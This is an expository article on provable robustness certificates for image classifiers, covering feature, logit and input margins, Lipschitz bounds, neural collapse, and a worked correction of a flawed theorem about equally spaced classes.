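# Class separation in feature space and provable lower bounds on adversarial robustness margins

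## Margins, perturbations and classes in feature space

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, and for most of these, someone who knows the network can usually flip the label by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers in adversarial robustness study this weakness, and some try to prove how large a change to a given picture must be before the network's label can flip. Training tends to separate pictures of different classes in the network's internal representation. Several theorems use the distance between classes in that representation to guarantee a minimum size for any change to the picture that flips the label, provided that small changes to the picture do not alter the representation too much.

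### The size of a change

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it is a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, defines an adversarial perturbation as a vector δ that lies within a set of permitted changes and, when added to x, makes the classifier choose a wrong class. The set should be small enough that no permitted change alters the true label.

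The permitted set usually contains every change up to some size ε in a chosen norm, which is a rule for measuring the length of a vector. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so a limit in this norm caps the change to each pixel but not the number of pixels that change (Serban, Poll and Visser, *Adversarial Examples*, 2018).

On CIFAR-10, the standard ℓ∞ limit on perturbations is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each can change by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range. The usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These limits allow such different changes that a statement about robustness means little unless it names the norm. Shifting all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays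 within the ℓ2 limit but is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 models on the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, more than on any of the other three leaderboards examined. The most robust of them labels 93.6% of unaltered test images correctly and 75.28% under attack. The perturbation size is a disputed convention. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the altered images. This objection concerns practical threats and does not affect the geometry, which is the same for any ε.

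### Three margins and a linear example

It helps to cut a classifier in two just before its last layer. Everything before the cut is the feature map, φ, which turns the image x into a feature vector φ(x), typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. The last layer is linear. For each class k it holds a weight vector w_k and a constant b_k, and it computes a score, or logit:

f_k(x) = w_k · φ(x) + b_k

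The class with the highest score wins. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, define three margins on this split.

The *input margin*, or true margin, of an image x is the size of the smallest perturbation, in a stated norm, that changes the predicted class. It equals the distance from x to the nearest decision boundary, and a robustness guarantee gives a lower bound on it.

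The *feature margin* is the distance from φ(x) to the nearest decision boundary in feature space. Because the last layer is linear, the boundary between the winning class i and a rival j is a flat hyperplane, and its distance has an exact formula:

(f_i(x) − f_j(x)) / ‖w_i − w_j‖

The feature margin is the smallest of these values over all rival classes j. The denominator is the ordinary length for ℓ2 distances and the sum of absolute values (the dual norm) for ℓ∞ distances.

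The *logit margin* is the highest score minus the second-highest, and it can be computed from one forward pass. It is proportional to the feature margin if all the weight vectors are equally far from one another, because the denominator above is then the same for every other class. Otherwise, the class with the second-highest score may not be the one whose boundary is nearest.

In a simple enough classifier the three margins agree up to scale. Let the input be a point in the plane and let the feature map just double it, φ(x) = 2x. There are two classes, with w₁ = (2, 3), b₁ = −10, w₂ = (−1, −1) and b₂ = 0. The input x = (3, 1) has feature vector (6, 2) and scores 8 and −8, so its logit margin is 16. The weight vectors differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the feature margin is 16/5 = 3.2. In terms of the original coordinates, the score difference is 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 10. It falls by at most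 10 per unit of distance, so the input margin is 1.6. A step of that length against the gradient does end on the boundary, at (2.04, −0.28). A second point gives the same proportions:

| Input | Logit margin | Feature margin (ℓ2) | Input margin (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 16 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| (1, 1) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The ratio is 10:2:1 everywhere in the plane. A different norm changes only the constants. For example, in ℓ∞ the input margin at (3, 1) is 16/14, or about 1.14.

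Deep networks lose this proportionality because their feature maps, unlike φ(x) = 2x, stretch space by different amounts at different points and in different directions. If a feature map magnifies small changes by 2 around one image and by 200 around another, the same feature margin can correspond to input margins that differ by a factor of 100.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certifiable networks, plots an example of this around one CIFAR-10 image. The logit margin of an ordinary 56-layer network falls from 10.2 to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. A second network, with a built-in limit on its sensitivity, has a logit margin of only about 0.34 at the image, but its prediction provably can't change within a distance of about 0.24. One image can't show how networks behave on average, but it does show that logit margins alone aren't enough to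 compare the robustness of two networks.

### Sensitivity

The usual way to put a number on stretching is the Lipschitz constant, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. For a function g it is the smallest L such that

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′.

The doubling map above has L = 2. The constant of a chain of functions, such as the layers of a network, is at most the product of the individual functions' constants. Under the ℓ2 norm, the constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can scale a vector's length. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1.

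This product is easy to compute but usually far too large. Eight layers with a factor of 5 each give a bound of 390,625, but the network may never stretch any actual pair of images nearly that much, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the one the next layer stretches most. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, points out that such bounds grow exponentially with depth, and that the local constant, which covers only a ball around one input, can be much smaller than the global one. Much of the difficulty in getting useful guarantees comes from this difference.

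### Classes inside the network

The centre of a class in feature space is the average of the feature vectors of its training images. *Class separation* is the distance or angle between the centres of different classes, or sometimes between their weight vectors. *Within-class spread* is how far the feature vectors of a class lie from its centre. Both affect the feature margin. Suppose the classifier assigns each feature vector to the nearest centre, and two centres lie 10 apart. A vector at its class centre is 5 from the boundary, but a vector that lies 4 from its centre, directly towards the other centre, is only 1 from the boundary.

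Separation also depends on the scale of the features. Multiplying every feature by 100 and dividing the last layer's weights by 100 moves the class centres 100 times further apart but leaves every prediction, and so every input margin, unchanged. It also multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the feature map by 100.

If ordinary training goes on long enough, the classes settle into a regular arrangement in feature space. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 networks from three architecture families on seven image datasets, and continued well after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. In this late phase, the features of each class shrink towards a single point. The class centres, measured from their common average, approach equal lengths and equal pairwise angles that are as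 wide as possible. The weight vectors line up with the centres, and the classifier ends up choosing the nearest centre. The paper calls this *neural collapse*. The centres form a *simplex arrangement*, formally a simplex equiangular tight frame.

In a simplex arrangement of C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centres is −1/(C−1), the smallest value that equal pairwise cosines can take. If C vectors of length 1 have pairwise cosines all equal to c, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C−1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(C−1), and it reaches that value when the vectors sum to zero. Two classes point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, ten are about 96 degrees apart, and a thousand are barely over 90 degrees apart. The distance between two centres of length 1 drops from 2 for two classes to 1.49 for ten, and it never goes below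 1.41, the distance between centres at right angles.

Papyan and colleagues counted better robustness among the benefits of collapse. However, collapse describes only where the feature map φ sends the unperturbed training images. An adversarial perturbation moves an image off the training points, and collapse does not describe how φ behaves between them.

### Attacks and certificates

There is no known efficient way to compute the exact input margin of a large network. Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy, the share of images that stay correctly classified under every permitted perturbation, is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so in practice exact methods do not scale. Researchers therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the input margin.

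An attack is a search for a perturbation that flips the class. If it finds one of size 0.07, the input margin is at most 0.07, because the margin is the size of the smallest such perturbation. An attack that finds nothing is much less informative, since there may be no such perturbation or the search may have been weak. Many past defences merely made the usual searches fail. The leaderboard's standard test, AutoAttack, runs four different attacks, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to flip. The share of test images that remain correct is the *robust accuracy under attack*, which is an upper estimate of the true robust accuracy. The 75.28% above is a robust accuracy under attack.

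A proof gives a lower bound on the input margin. If a theorem or an algorithm shows that no perturbation smaller than r changes the class at x, then the input margin at x is at least r, and r is a *certified radius*. The *looseness* of the certificate is the input margin minus r. It is as hard to compute as the input margin, but a successful attack gives an upper bound on it. For example, if the certified radius is 0.24 and an attack of size 0.40 succeeds, the looseness is at most 0.16. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and that have a certified radius of at least a stated size. It can be far below true robust accuracy, especially if training did not account for certification.

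A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as Brau and colleagues stress. If a network confidently classifies a picture of a truck as a cat, a certificate for that picture guarantees only that the network classifies all the neighbouring pictures as cats too. Measuring certified accuracy therefore also requires checking the predictions against the known labels of a test set.

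Robustness and certifiability do not always occur together. A linear classifier is easy to certify because there is a formula for an input's distance to the decision boundary, but those distances may be tiny. A network may also be hard to fool even though no one can prove that it is. This is common after *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to raise its loss as much as possible within a stated size limit.

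### Where the question came from

Margins are older than deep learning. The support vector machine, which dates in its modern form from 1992, separates classes with the hyperplane in feature space that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Its features come from a formula that the designer chooses beforehand, so the feature map is not learned.

The standard support vector machine penalises long weight vectors. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved an exact link between this penalty and robustness for linear classifiers. When no hyperplane separates the data perfectly, the penalty is equivalent to training against the worst disturbance of the training points up to a fixed total size. The proof rests on the fact that a disturbance of length at most c can change the score w · x by at most c‖w‖, which is the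 penalty.

Attacks on classifiers also date back to at least 2004, when researchers fooled linear spam filters by altering the text of an e-mail. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, used gradients to find inputs that evade support vector machines and neural networks. Independently, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that perturbations too small to see can fool deep image classifiers, and introduced the name "adversarial examples".

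Szegedy and colleagues also offered the first explanation of adversarial examples in terms of Lipschitz constants. They bounded how much each layer could amplify a change in its input and found the bounds large. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits them with the first upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a neural network, the product of the layers' spectral norms. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small enough bound would rule out adversarial examples, but that a large one does not prove they exist.

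Later work on neural collapse showed that training can separate the classes in feature space about as well as geometry allows. Yet an imperceptible change to an image can still change the prediction of a network with this separation. This raises the question of when distance between classes in feature space guarantees distance from an input to the decision boundary in input space.

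## The basic theorem: feature margin divided by sensitivity

If the feature map φ has Lipschitz constant L, an input perturbation of size r moves the feature vector by at most Lr. To change the prediction, the perturbation must move the feature vector to a decision boundary, which is at least the feature margin away. The prediction therefore can't change unless r is at least the feature margin divided by L.

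### The certificate for a linear last layer

Suppose the network predicts class y at the input x, and let k be any rival class. The lead of y over k is the difference between their scores:

g_k(x) = f_y(x) − f_k(x) = (w_y − w_k) · φ(x) + b_y − b_k

Now add a perturbation δ. The constants cancel, so the lead changes by (w_y − w_k) · (φ(x + δ) − φ(x)). The size of a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and the second vector here has length at most L‖δ‖. The lead therefore shrinks by at most ‖w_y − w_k‖ L ‖δ‖, and it stays positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below g_k(x) / (L ‖w_y − w_k‖). Since y has to stay ahead of every rival, the certified radius is the smallest of these values:

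r(x) = (1/L) · min over k ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_k(x)) / ‖w_y − w_k‖

The minimum is the feature margin. For the doubling map φ(x) = 2x, the point (3, 1) has a feature margin of 3.2 and L is 2, so the certificate is 3.2/2 = 1.6, which is the exact input margin.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama's *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) gives this inequality as one of two certificates for deep networks. Wu and Yu's *Understanding Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses it to justify a training method that raises the feature margin and holds L near 1, because the input margin of a deep network can't be optimised directly.

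### The certificate for the whole score function

The more common certificate does not split off the last layer. It treats the network as a single function F from the image to the list of scores, with its own Lipschitz constant L_F. In the ℓ2 norm the radius is

r(x) = (logit margin at x) / (√2 L_F)

A perturbation δ moves the list of scores at most L_F‖δ‖ in ℓ2 distance. The most efficient way to narrow the gap between two scores is to lower the higher one and raise the lower one by the same amount a. This narrows the gap by 2a and moves the list a distance of √2 a. A movement of length m can therefore narrow the gap by at most √2 m, which explains the factor of √2.

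Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove the version for other norms in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. If L_F is defined using the ℓp norm for both inputs and scores, the factor √2 becomes 2^(1−1/p). This factor is 1 for ℓ1 and 2 for ℓ∞, where both scores can move by the full amount at once.

The two certificates can differ even for a linear network. In the doubling example, L_F is about 7.73, so the second certificate at (3, 1) is 16 / (√2 × 7.73), or about 1.46, while the true margin is 1.6. It is smaller because the direction in which the scores change most is not quite the direction that reduces the gap between them fastest. If L_F is computed as L times the spectral norm of the last layer, the second certificate cannot exceed the first, because ‖w_y − w_k‖ is at most √2 times that norm. A sharper L_F, computed directly, can make the second certificate larger, for example when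 the last layer gives no weight to the direction in which the features are most sensitive.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid both sources of loss by using the Lipschitz constant of each score difference g_k. In their picture, the graph of g_k lies inside a double cone with its tip at height g_k(x) and sides of slope plus and minus that constant. The graph therefore can't reach zero closer to x than g_k(x) divided by the constant. In the doubling example the score difference has constant 10, so the bound is 16/10, which is again the exact margin.

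### Local constants

A single constant for the whole input space has to cover the steepest place anywhere, including places no permitted perturbation can reach. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, had already given a local certificate. It uses only the slopes inside a ball of radius R around x:

r(x) = min { R, min over k ≠ y of g_k(x) / (largest slope of g_k within the ball) }

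The slope is the length of the gradient in the dual norm. The cap at R is necessary because the largest slope inside the ball does not limit slopes outside it. A larger ball raises the cap but may include steeper regions, so the theorem lets R be chosen to give the largest lower bound.

The proof tracks how the lead g_k changes along the straight line from x to x + δ. The lead can reach zero only if ‖δ‖ times the average slope along that line is at least g_k(x). The attacker's direction is unknown, so the proof replaces the average slope with the largest slope in the ball. This replacement causes most of the looseness of a local certificate. The original theorem requires differentiable scores, but Weng and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks, whose scores are not differentiable everywhere.

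Hein and Andriushchenko argue that a global Lipschitz constant is poorly suited to an ideal robust classifier. The output of such a classifier barely changes within large regions and changes sharply between them, so the narrow transitions alone determine the global constant. In their experiments with networks of one hidden layer, local bounds on the constant were up to 8 times smaller than global ones.

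Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the sources of looseness in certificates for a small image classifier. With ordinary training, the computed upper bound on the global constant was about 40 times the largest gradient they found. Replacing the global constant with the local one improved the estimate by a factor of only 1.13, and the smallest perturbation an attack found was 1.82 times the size estimated from the local constant. The median certificate was 0.012, against a median successful attack of 0.97. After training that rewarded large certificates, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certificate rose to 1.02. These factors are rough because the largest gradient found is only a lower bound on the true constant. Still, they suggest that much of the eightfold gain in the earlier experiments may have come from loose bounds on the global constant rather than from locality.

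### Distances between class centres

Class separation has not yet appeared in any of these formulas. It enters when the classifier assigns each feature vector to the nearest class centre, as networks come to do under neural collapse. Let μ_k be the centre of class k. Suppose that any two centres lie at least Δ apart and that φ(x) lies within ρ of the centre of its own class, y. Then the certified radius is at least

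(Δ − 2ρ) / (2L)

The proof needs only the triangle inequality. After a perturbation δ, the feature vector lies at most ρ + L‖δ‖ from μ_y, since it started within ρ and moved by at most L‖δ‖. Every other centre is at least Δ from μ_y, so the feature vector is at least Δ − ρ − L‖δ‖ from any of them. Its own centre is still the nearest if

ρ + L‖δ‖ < Δ − ρ − L‖δ‖

which rearranges to ‖δ‖ < (Δ − 2ρ) / (2L). Once the spread reaches half the separation, the bound is zero and guarantees nothing.

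In the earlier example, the two centres are 10 apart and the feature vector is 4 from its own centre, so the guaranteed feature margin is 1. With L = 5, the certified radius is 0.2. The guaranteed margin is exact in that example because the vector is displaced directly towards the other centre. If it were displaced by the same distance at right angles to that direction, it would still be 5 from the boundary, and the guaranteed margin would be a fifth of the actual margin.

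The first certificate avoids this loss because choosing the nearest centre is the same as using a linear last layer with w_k = μ_k and b_k = −‖μ_k‖²/2, so the earlier formula gives the exact feature margin of each vector. The bound in terms of Δ and ρ is cruder, but it covers every input whose features lie within ρ of their centre, without a separate calculation for each.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives a closely related construction that uses the training examples as the centres. The network's score for a class is minus the ℓ∞ distance from the input to the nearest training example of that class. If examples of different classes lie more than 2r apart, each one scores 0 for its own class and less than −2r for every other. Each score has Lipschitz constant 1, so a perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε shrinks the gap between two scores by at most 2ε. Every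 training example therefore has a certified radius of at least r, half the separation. A new image at distance ρ from the nearest training example of its class has a certified radius of at least r − ρ.

### What the bound assumes

L has to be a valid upper bound over the whole perturbation ball. Slopes measured at the training images, or at random points near them, give only a lower estimate of L, and dividing the margin by too small an L gives too large a radius. Weng and colleagues sample gradients around an input and estimate the largest one with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. This gives a useful score for large networks, but Luo and colleagues point out that it is not a formal certificate. Getting a true upper bound tends to mean either accepting a loose value or designing the network around the calculation. Because an image can't leave the range of valid pixel values,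 a local constant has to hold only for the part of the ball inside that range, which helps slightly.

The constant must also use the same norm as the perturbation. A constant that compares ℓ2 distances certifies ℓ2 perturbations, and converting the result to ℓ∞ means dividing it by the square root of the number of dimensions, about 55 for CIFAR-10. An ℓ2 certificate of 0.5 therefore covers ℓ∞ changes of about 0.009, or 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 colour scale. By the same conversion, Tsuzuku and colleagues' median ℓ2 certificate of 1.02 converts to 0.036 in ℓ∞.

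The bound on spread has to hold for the test input. One forward pass is enough to check this for a given image, because it gives the distance from the image's features to each centre. For unseen images, the spread of the training features is not a reliable bound. After neural collapse, the training features may lie almost exactly at the centres while the features of new images scatter widely.

A weaker guarantee needs only the average spread over the whole population of images. Alqithami (2026), in *CÆNL*, notes that the nearest-centre rule can make an error only if a feature vector lies at least Δ/2 from its own centre. With equally common classes, the error rate is therefore at most 4W/Δ², where W is the mean squared distance from feature vectors to their centres. The same reasoning extends to margins, since at most a fraction W/ρ² of images can lie ρ or further from their centres. With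 Δ = 10 and W = 0.25, at least 96% of images lie within 2.5 of their centres and so have feature margins of at least 2.5. As before, a feature margin must be divided by L to give an input margin.

Alqithami adds that a trained last layer need not follow the nearest-centre rule. If its boundaries lie elsewhere, the distance between centres does not determine the feature margin, and the certificate has to use the layer's actual weight vectors.

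### Why only the ratio counts

Multiplying every feature by ten also multiplies Δ, ρ and L by ten, so the bound becomes (10Δ − 20ρ) / (20L), which equals the original (Δ − 2ρ) / (2L). A separation of 50 in one network and 5 in another is therefore no evidence that the first is more robust. The two networks can be compared by Δ/L and ρ/L together.

*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about whole networks. Dividing the scores of any network with a finite Lipschitz constant L by L gives a network with constant 1 and leaves the predictions, accuracy and true robustness unchanged. A Lipschitz constant of 1 is therefore no achievement in itself, and the question is how large the margin is after this rescaling.

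Ordinary training lets the scale change. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, falls as the correct class's lead grows, and a network can increase that lead by scaling up its scores without moving any decision boundary. Measuring separation by angles removes the dependence on scale, but an angle between class centres does not limit L.

### A feature map in one dimension

A one-dimensional example shows how far the bound can lie from the truth. There are two inputs, −1 and +1, in different classes. The feature map is

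φ(t) = clip((t − c)/τ, −1, 1)

where clip replaces anything below −1 by −1 and anything above 1 by 1. The map is a ramp of half-width τ centred at c, and flat on both sides. It is also a genuine, if tiny, neural network, because two ReLU units can build it. The classifier decides by the sign of φ, so its boundary is at t = c.

In all three settings below, the two inputs have features of exactly −1 and +1. The separation Δ is 2, the spread ρ is 0 and L is 1/τ, so the bound (Δ − 2ρ)/(2L) equals τ.

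| c | τ | L | Certified radius | Input margin at −1 | Input margin at +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

With the gentle ramp, the bound is exact. Making the ramp steep leaves the boundary where it was, so the classifier is as robust as before, but the certificate drops to a hundredth of the true margin. The steep ramp is an example of the sharp transition that Hein and Andriushchenko describe. Their local certificate stays close to the true margin. Around +1 the map is flat out to a distance of 0.99, so the local certificate is 0.99.

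Moving the steep ramp to c = 0.98 leaves the features, the separation, the spread and the constant the same as in the row above, so the bound does not change. But the margin at +1 falls from 1 to 0.02. Knowing only the features of the two data points is therefore not enough to tell these networks apart. The local certificate at +1 falls to 0.01 because it depends on the map between the data points.

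At c = 0.99, the margin at +1 is 0.01 and the bound is exact again. Δ, ρ and L alone therefore cannot guarantee a larger radius, since this network has the same three values and a margin no bigger than the bound. With no limit on L, no positive radius is guaranteed, because setting c = 1 − τ and shrinking τ brings the boundary arbitrarily close to +1 while the two features stay at −1 and +1.

In the ramp example, only one of the two inputs is vulnerable to small perturbations. Alqithami proves a stronger version with four data points in the plane and ReLU feature maps that dip sharply beside every point. The features and scores at the four points are the same for every map, and all four points are classified correctly. But for any ε > 0, there is a map for which a perturbation smaller than ε can change the predicted class at each of the four points.

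### When the bound is exact

The certificate equals the input margin only if the feature map stretches the shortest path to the decision boundary by the full factor L at every step and the features move straight towards the boundary in feature space. Hein and Andriushchenko show that linear classifiers meet both conditions if the certificate uses the Lipschitz constants of the score differences. Signed distance functions, a much larger family of scores, also meet both conditions.

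For a classifier with two classes, the signed distance function d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest point of the other class's region, with a positive sign on one side of the boundary and a negative sign on the other. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) proves that d has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. If x and z lie on the same side, going from x to z and then to the boundary can't be shorter than going straight from x to the boundary, so their distances to the boundary differ by at most ‖x − z‖. If they lie on opposite sides, the segment between them crosses the boundary, so their distances to it add up to at most ‖x − z‖. With L = 1, the certificate for the score d is |d(x)|, the input margin itself.

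Every two-class classifier with a boundary therefore has a score that certifies it exactly, however fragile the classifier is. For the boundary at c = 0.98, the signed distance is t − 0.98, which equals 0.02 at +1 and −1.98 at −1, the true margins in the table. The steep ramp makes the same decisions as the signed distance, but only the signed distance gives tight certificates. The scores at +1 and −1 are again 2 apart, though the boundary is now far from halfway between them.

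Béthune and colleagues conclude that limiting the Lipschitz constant restricts the slope of the score around a decision boundary but not the boundary's shape. They trained a network with constant 1 to fit the signed distance d(x) to the fourth iteration of a Koch snowflake, a curve built by adding ever smaller corners. They also note that such a score makes attacks trivial to find, because one step of length |d(x)| against the gradient lands on the boundary. This does not reduce robustness, since no shorter step could reach the boundary.

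Evaluating d(x) for an existing deep network is hard because it means computing the network's input margin, which is the problem the certificate was meant to avoid. Brau and colleagues describe signed distance classifiers, whose training aims to make the score match this distance by giving it a gradient of length exactly 1. If a smooth score has such a gradient throughout a region containing the boundary, it equals the signed distance near that boundary. Where the gradient is shorter, the score rises more slowly than the distance, so the certified radius is smaller than the true margin.

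### Minimum and average margins

The bound for class centres uses the smallest distance between any two centres and the largest spread of any feature vector, so it is a worst-case guarantee. Wu and Yu ask what happens to the other inputs when training improves the worst case. They define the *minimum margin* as the smallest distance from any training example to the boundary, and the *average margin* as the mean of those distances.

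The cleanest experiment trains logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. A hyperplane can separate these images perfectly, and an earlier theorem shows that gradient descent then converges to the support vector machine's solution, which has the largest possible minimum margin. The minimum margin rose towards that value throughout training, but the average margin dropped sharply after the first few passes through the data and kept falling even after the classifier had stopped making training errors. The average margin also fell on test images, and the perturbations needed to change how typical images were classified became harder to see.

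Suppose one class has nine points at (4, 0) and one at (0, 1), and the other class is its mirror image through the origin. A boundary at 45 degrees gives the nine points a margin of 2.83 and the single point 0.71. The boundary that maximises the minimum margin is tilted to increase the single point's margin, and gives all ten points a margin of 0.97. This raises the minimum from 0.71 to 0.97 but lowers the average from 2.62 to 0.97.

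The classifier is linear and its features are the raw inputs, so L is 1 throughout and a change in sensitivity can't explain either result. Every margin also has an exact formula. Wu and Yu saw the same pattern in deep networks but could only approximate the margins, so they have weaker evidence for their suggestion that the pattern explains why deep networks are fragile. They don't think the conflict is inevitable, and it disappears on highly symmetric data.

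## The theorem for equally spaced classes and its missing assumption

The certificates so far take the distance from an input's feature vector to the nearest decision boundary and divide it by L. A simpler guarantee would be convenient for training methods that push classes apart. Its radius would depend only on L and the angle between the classes, and it would hold for every correctly classified image. A theorem from May 2026 states such a guarantee, but it is false as stated and needs one more, demanding assumption to be true. The theorem accompanies a training method that spreads the class weight vectors towards a simplex arrangement, and networks trained with this method did well under attack.

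### The claim and its proof

The theorem concerns a classifier without the constants b_k, in which every feature vector and every weight vector has length 1. The score of class k is then the cosine of the angle between φ(x) and w_k, so the class whose weight vector makes the smallest angle with φ(x) wins. Let θ be the smallest angle between any two weight vectors. The constant L compares ℓ∞ changes to the input with ℓ2 changes to the features:

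‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖∞

The claim is that no ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε changes the prediction at a correctly classified input, provided that

ε < sin(θ/2) / L

Two unit vectors at an angle θ are 2 sin(θ/2) apart, so sin(θ/2) is half the distance between the two closest weight vectors, which is also the distance from either one to the boundary between their classes.

The proof has three steps. Step 1 is the assertion that the logit margin at x is at least sin(θ/2). The worst case is taken to be φ(x) lying in the plane of w_y and the closest rival's weight vector, and the rest is left to "elementary geometric arguments". In step 2, the perturbation moves the feature vector, and therefore each score, by at most Lε. In step 3, the winning score falls by at most Lε and the rival's score rises by at most Lε, leaving a margin of at least sin(θ/2) − 2Lε. The proof's stated conclusion is that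 the margin stays positive for every ε below sin(θ/2)/L.

Step 2 is correct. Step 3 contains a slip, because sin(θ/2) − 2Lε is positive only for ε below sin(θ/2)/(2L), and otherwise the argument proves nothing. If this were the only problem, the theorem would lose only a factor of two.

The error in step 1 is more serious. In the plane of the two weight vectors, the worst position for φ(x) is just on the correct side of the line that bisects the angle between them. The two scores are nearly equal there, so the logit margin is close to zero however large θ is.

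A classifier with one input t, between 0 and π, shows this. Let φ(t) = (cos t, sin t), and let the weight vectors be (1, 0) and (−1, 0). They point in opposite directions, so θ is 180 degrees and sin(θ/2) is 1. The straight-line distance between two points on a circle never exceeds the arc between them, so L is 1, and the theorem gives every input a radius of 1. The decision boundary is at 90 degrees. At t = 89 degrees, the scores are 0.0175 and −0.0175, so the logit margin is 0.035, but according to step 1 it should be at least 1. Raising t by slightly more than one degree, or 0.0175 radians, flips the label and moves the feature vector by only about 0.0175, so the theorem's radius is 57 times too large.

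Replacing sin(θ/2) with a smaller positive constant would not fix the theorem. If a network with a continuous feature map gives two images different labels, the label must change somewhere as the first image is gradually blended into the second. Blends just before the change have input margins arbitrarily close to zero. The proof requires only that y be the label with the highest score, and these blends meet that condition. A fixed positive radius can therefore be guaranteed only for inputs some distance inside their class's region.

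### The repaired theorem

The missing assumption is that the feature vector lies close to its own class's weight vector. Suppose that the angle between φ(x) and w_y is at most α, and that α is less than θ/2. Then the input margin at x is at least

sin(θ/2 − α) / L

To prove this, take any rival class k and let θ_k be the angle between w_y and w_k, which is at least θ. Let n be the unit vector in the direction of w_y − w_k. The boundary between the two classes is the hyperplane through the origin perpendicular to n. The weight vectors have equal length, so they form an isosceles triangle with the origin, and the angle between n and w_y is 90° − θ_k/2. The feature vector is within an angle α of w_y, so its angle with n is at most 90° − θ_k/2 + α.

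The distance from φ(x) to the boundary is n · φ(x), the cosine of that last angle. It is therefore at least cos(90° − θ_k/2 + α), which equals sin(θ_k/2 − α). Since θ_k/2 lies between θ/2 and 90°, this is at least sin(θ/2 − α). This bound holds for every rival, so the feature margin is at least sin(θ/2 − α). Dividing by L gives the result.

The original theorem is the special case α = 0, where the radius is sin(θ/2)/L and every feature vector coincides with its class's weight vector. This happens under full neural collapse when the features are centred on the origin.

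Even at full collapse, the original proof does not work, although its bound is correct. When φ(x) = w_y, the winning score is 1 and the closest rival's score is cos θ, so the logit margin is 1 − cos θ = 2 sin²(θ/2). A perturbation of size ε can reduce that margin by at most ‖w_y − w_k‖Lε = 2 sin(θ/2)Lε, so the prediction cannot change while ε is below sin(θ/2)/L. Step 1 of the original proof fails when θ is below 60 degrees, because the logit margin is then smaller than sin(θ/2).

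The repaired bound can be improved a little. In the one-number example, it gives a radius of 1 at t = 0, while the true margin is π/2, or 1.57. The sine is a straight-line distance through the inside of the unit sphere, but features of length 1 stay on its surface. As the input moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, the features trace a path of length at most L‖δ‖ on the sphere, and they must turn through at least θ/2 − α to reach a boundary. The radius is therefore at least (θ/2 − α)/L, with the angles in radians. This bound is exact for every t in the example. For ten classes in a simplex arrangement at full collapse, it raises the guaranteed radius from 0.745/L to 0.841/L. The sine version is slightly weaker but requires the features to have length 1 only at x, which matters for normalisation, discussed below.

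The earlier bound for class centres, (Δ − 2ρ)/(2L), also applies here if we use the weight vectors as the centres. With Δ = 2 sin(θ/2) and ρ = 2 sin(α/2), it becomes (sin(θ/2) − 2 sin(α/2))/L. This bound is never larger than the repaired one, because it doesn't use the features' unit length. For ten classes and α = 20 degrees, the bound for centres is 0.398/L and the repaired bound is 0.472/L.

### The corollary

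A corollary in the same work gives a certified radius of

(logit margin at x) / (2L)

This result is correct. It uses the actual logit margin at x, so it needs no assumption about α. It also matches the ℓ∞ version of the earlier certificate for the whole score function.

But the corollary is often loose, because it uses 2 in place of ‖w_y − w_k‖, and two unit vectors are 2 apart only if they point in opposite directions. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) divides by the actual distance instead, for networks whose feature map has ℓ2 constant 1 and whose last-layer weight vectors are each rescaled to length 1.

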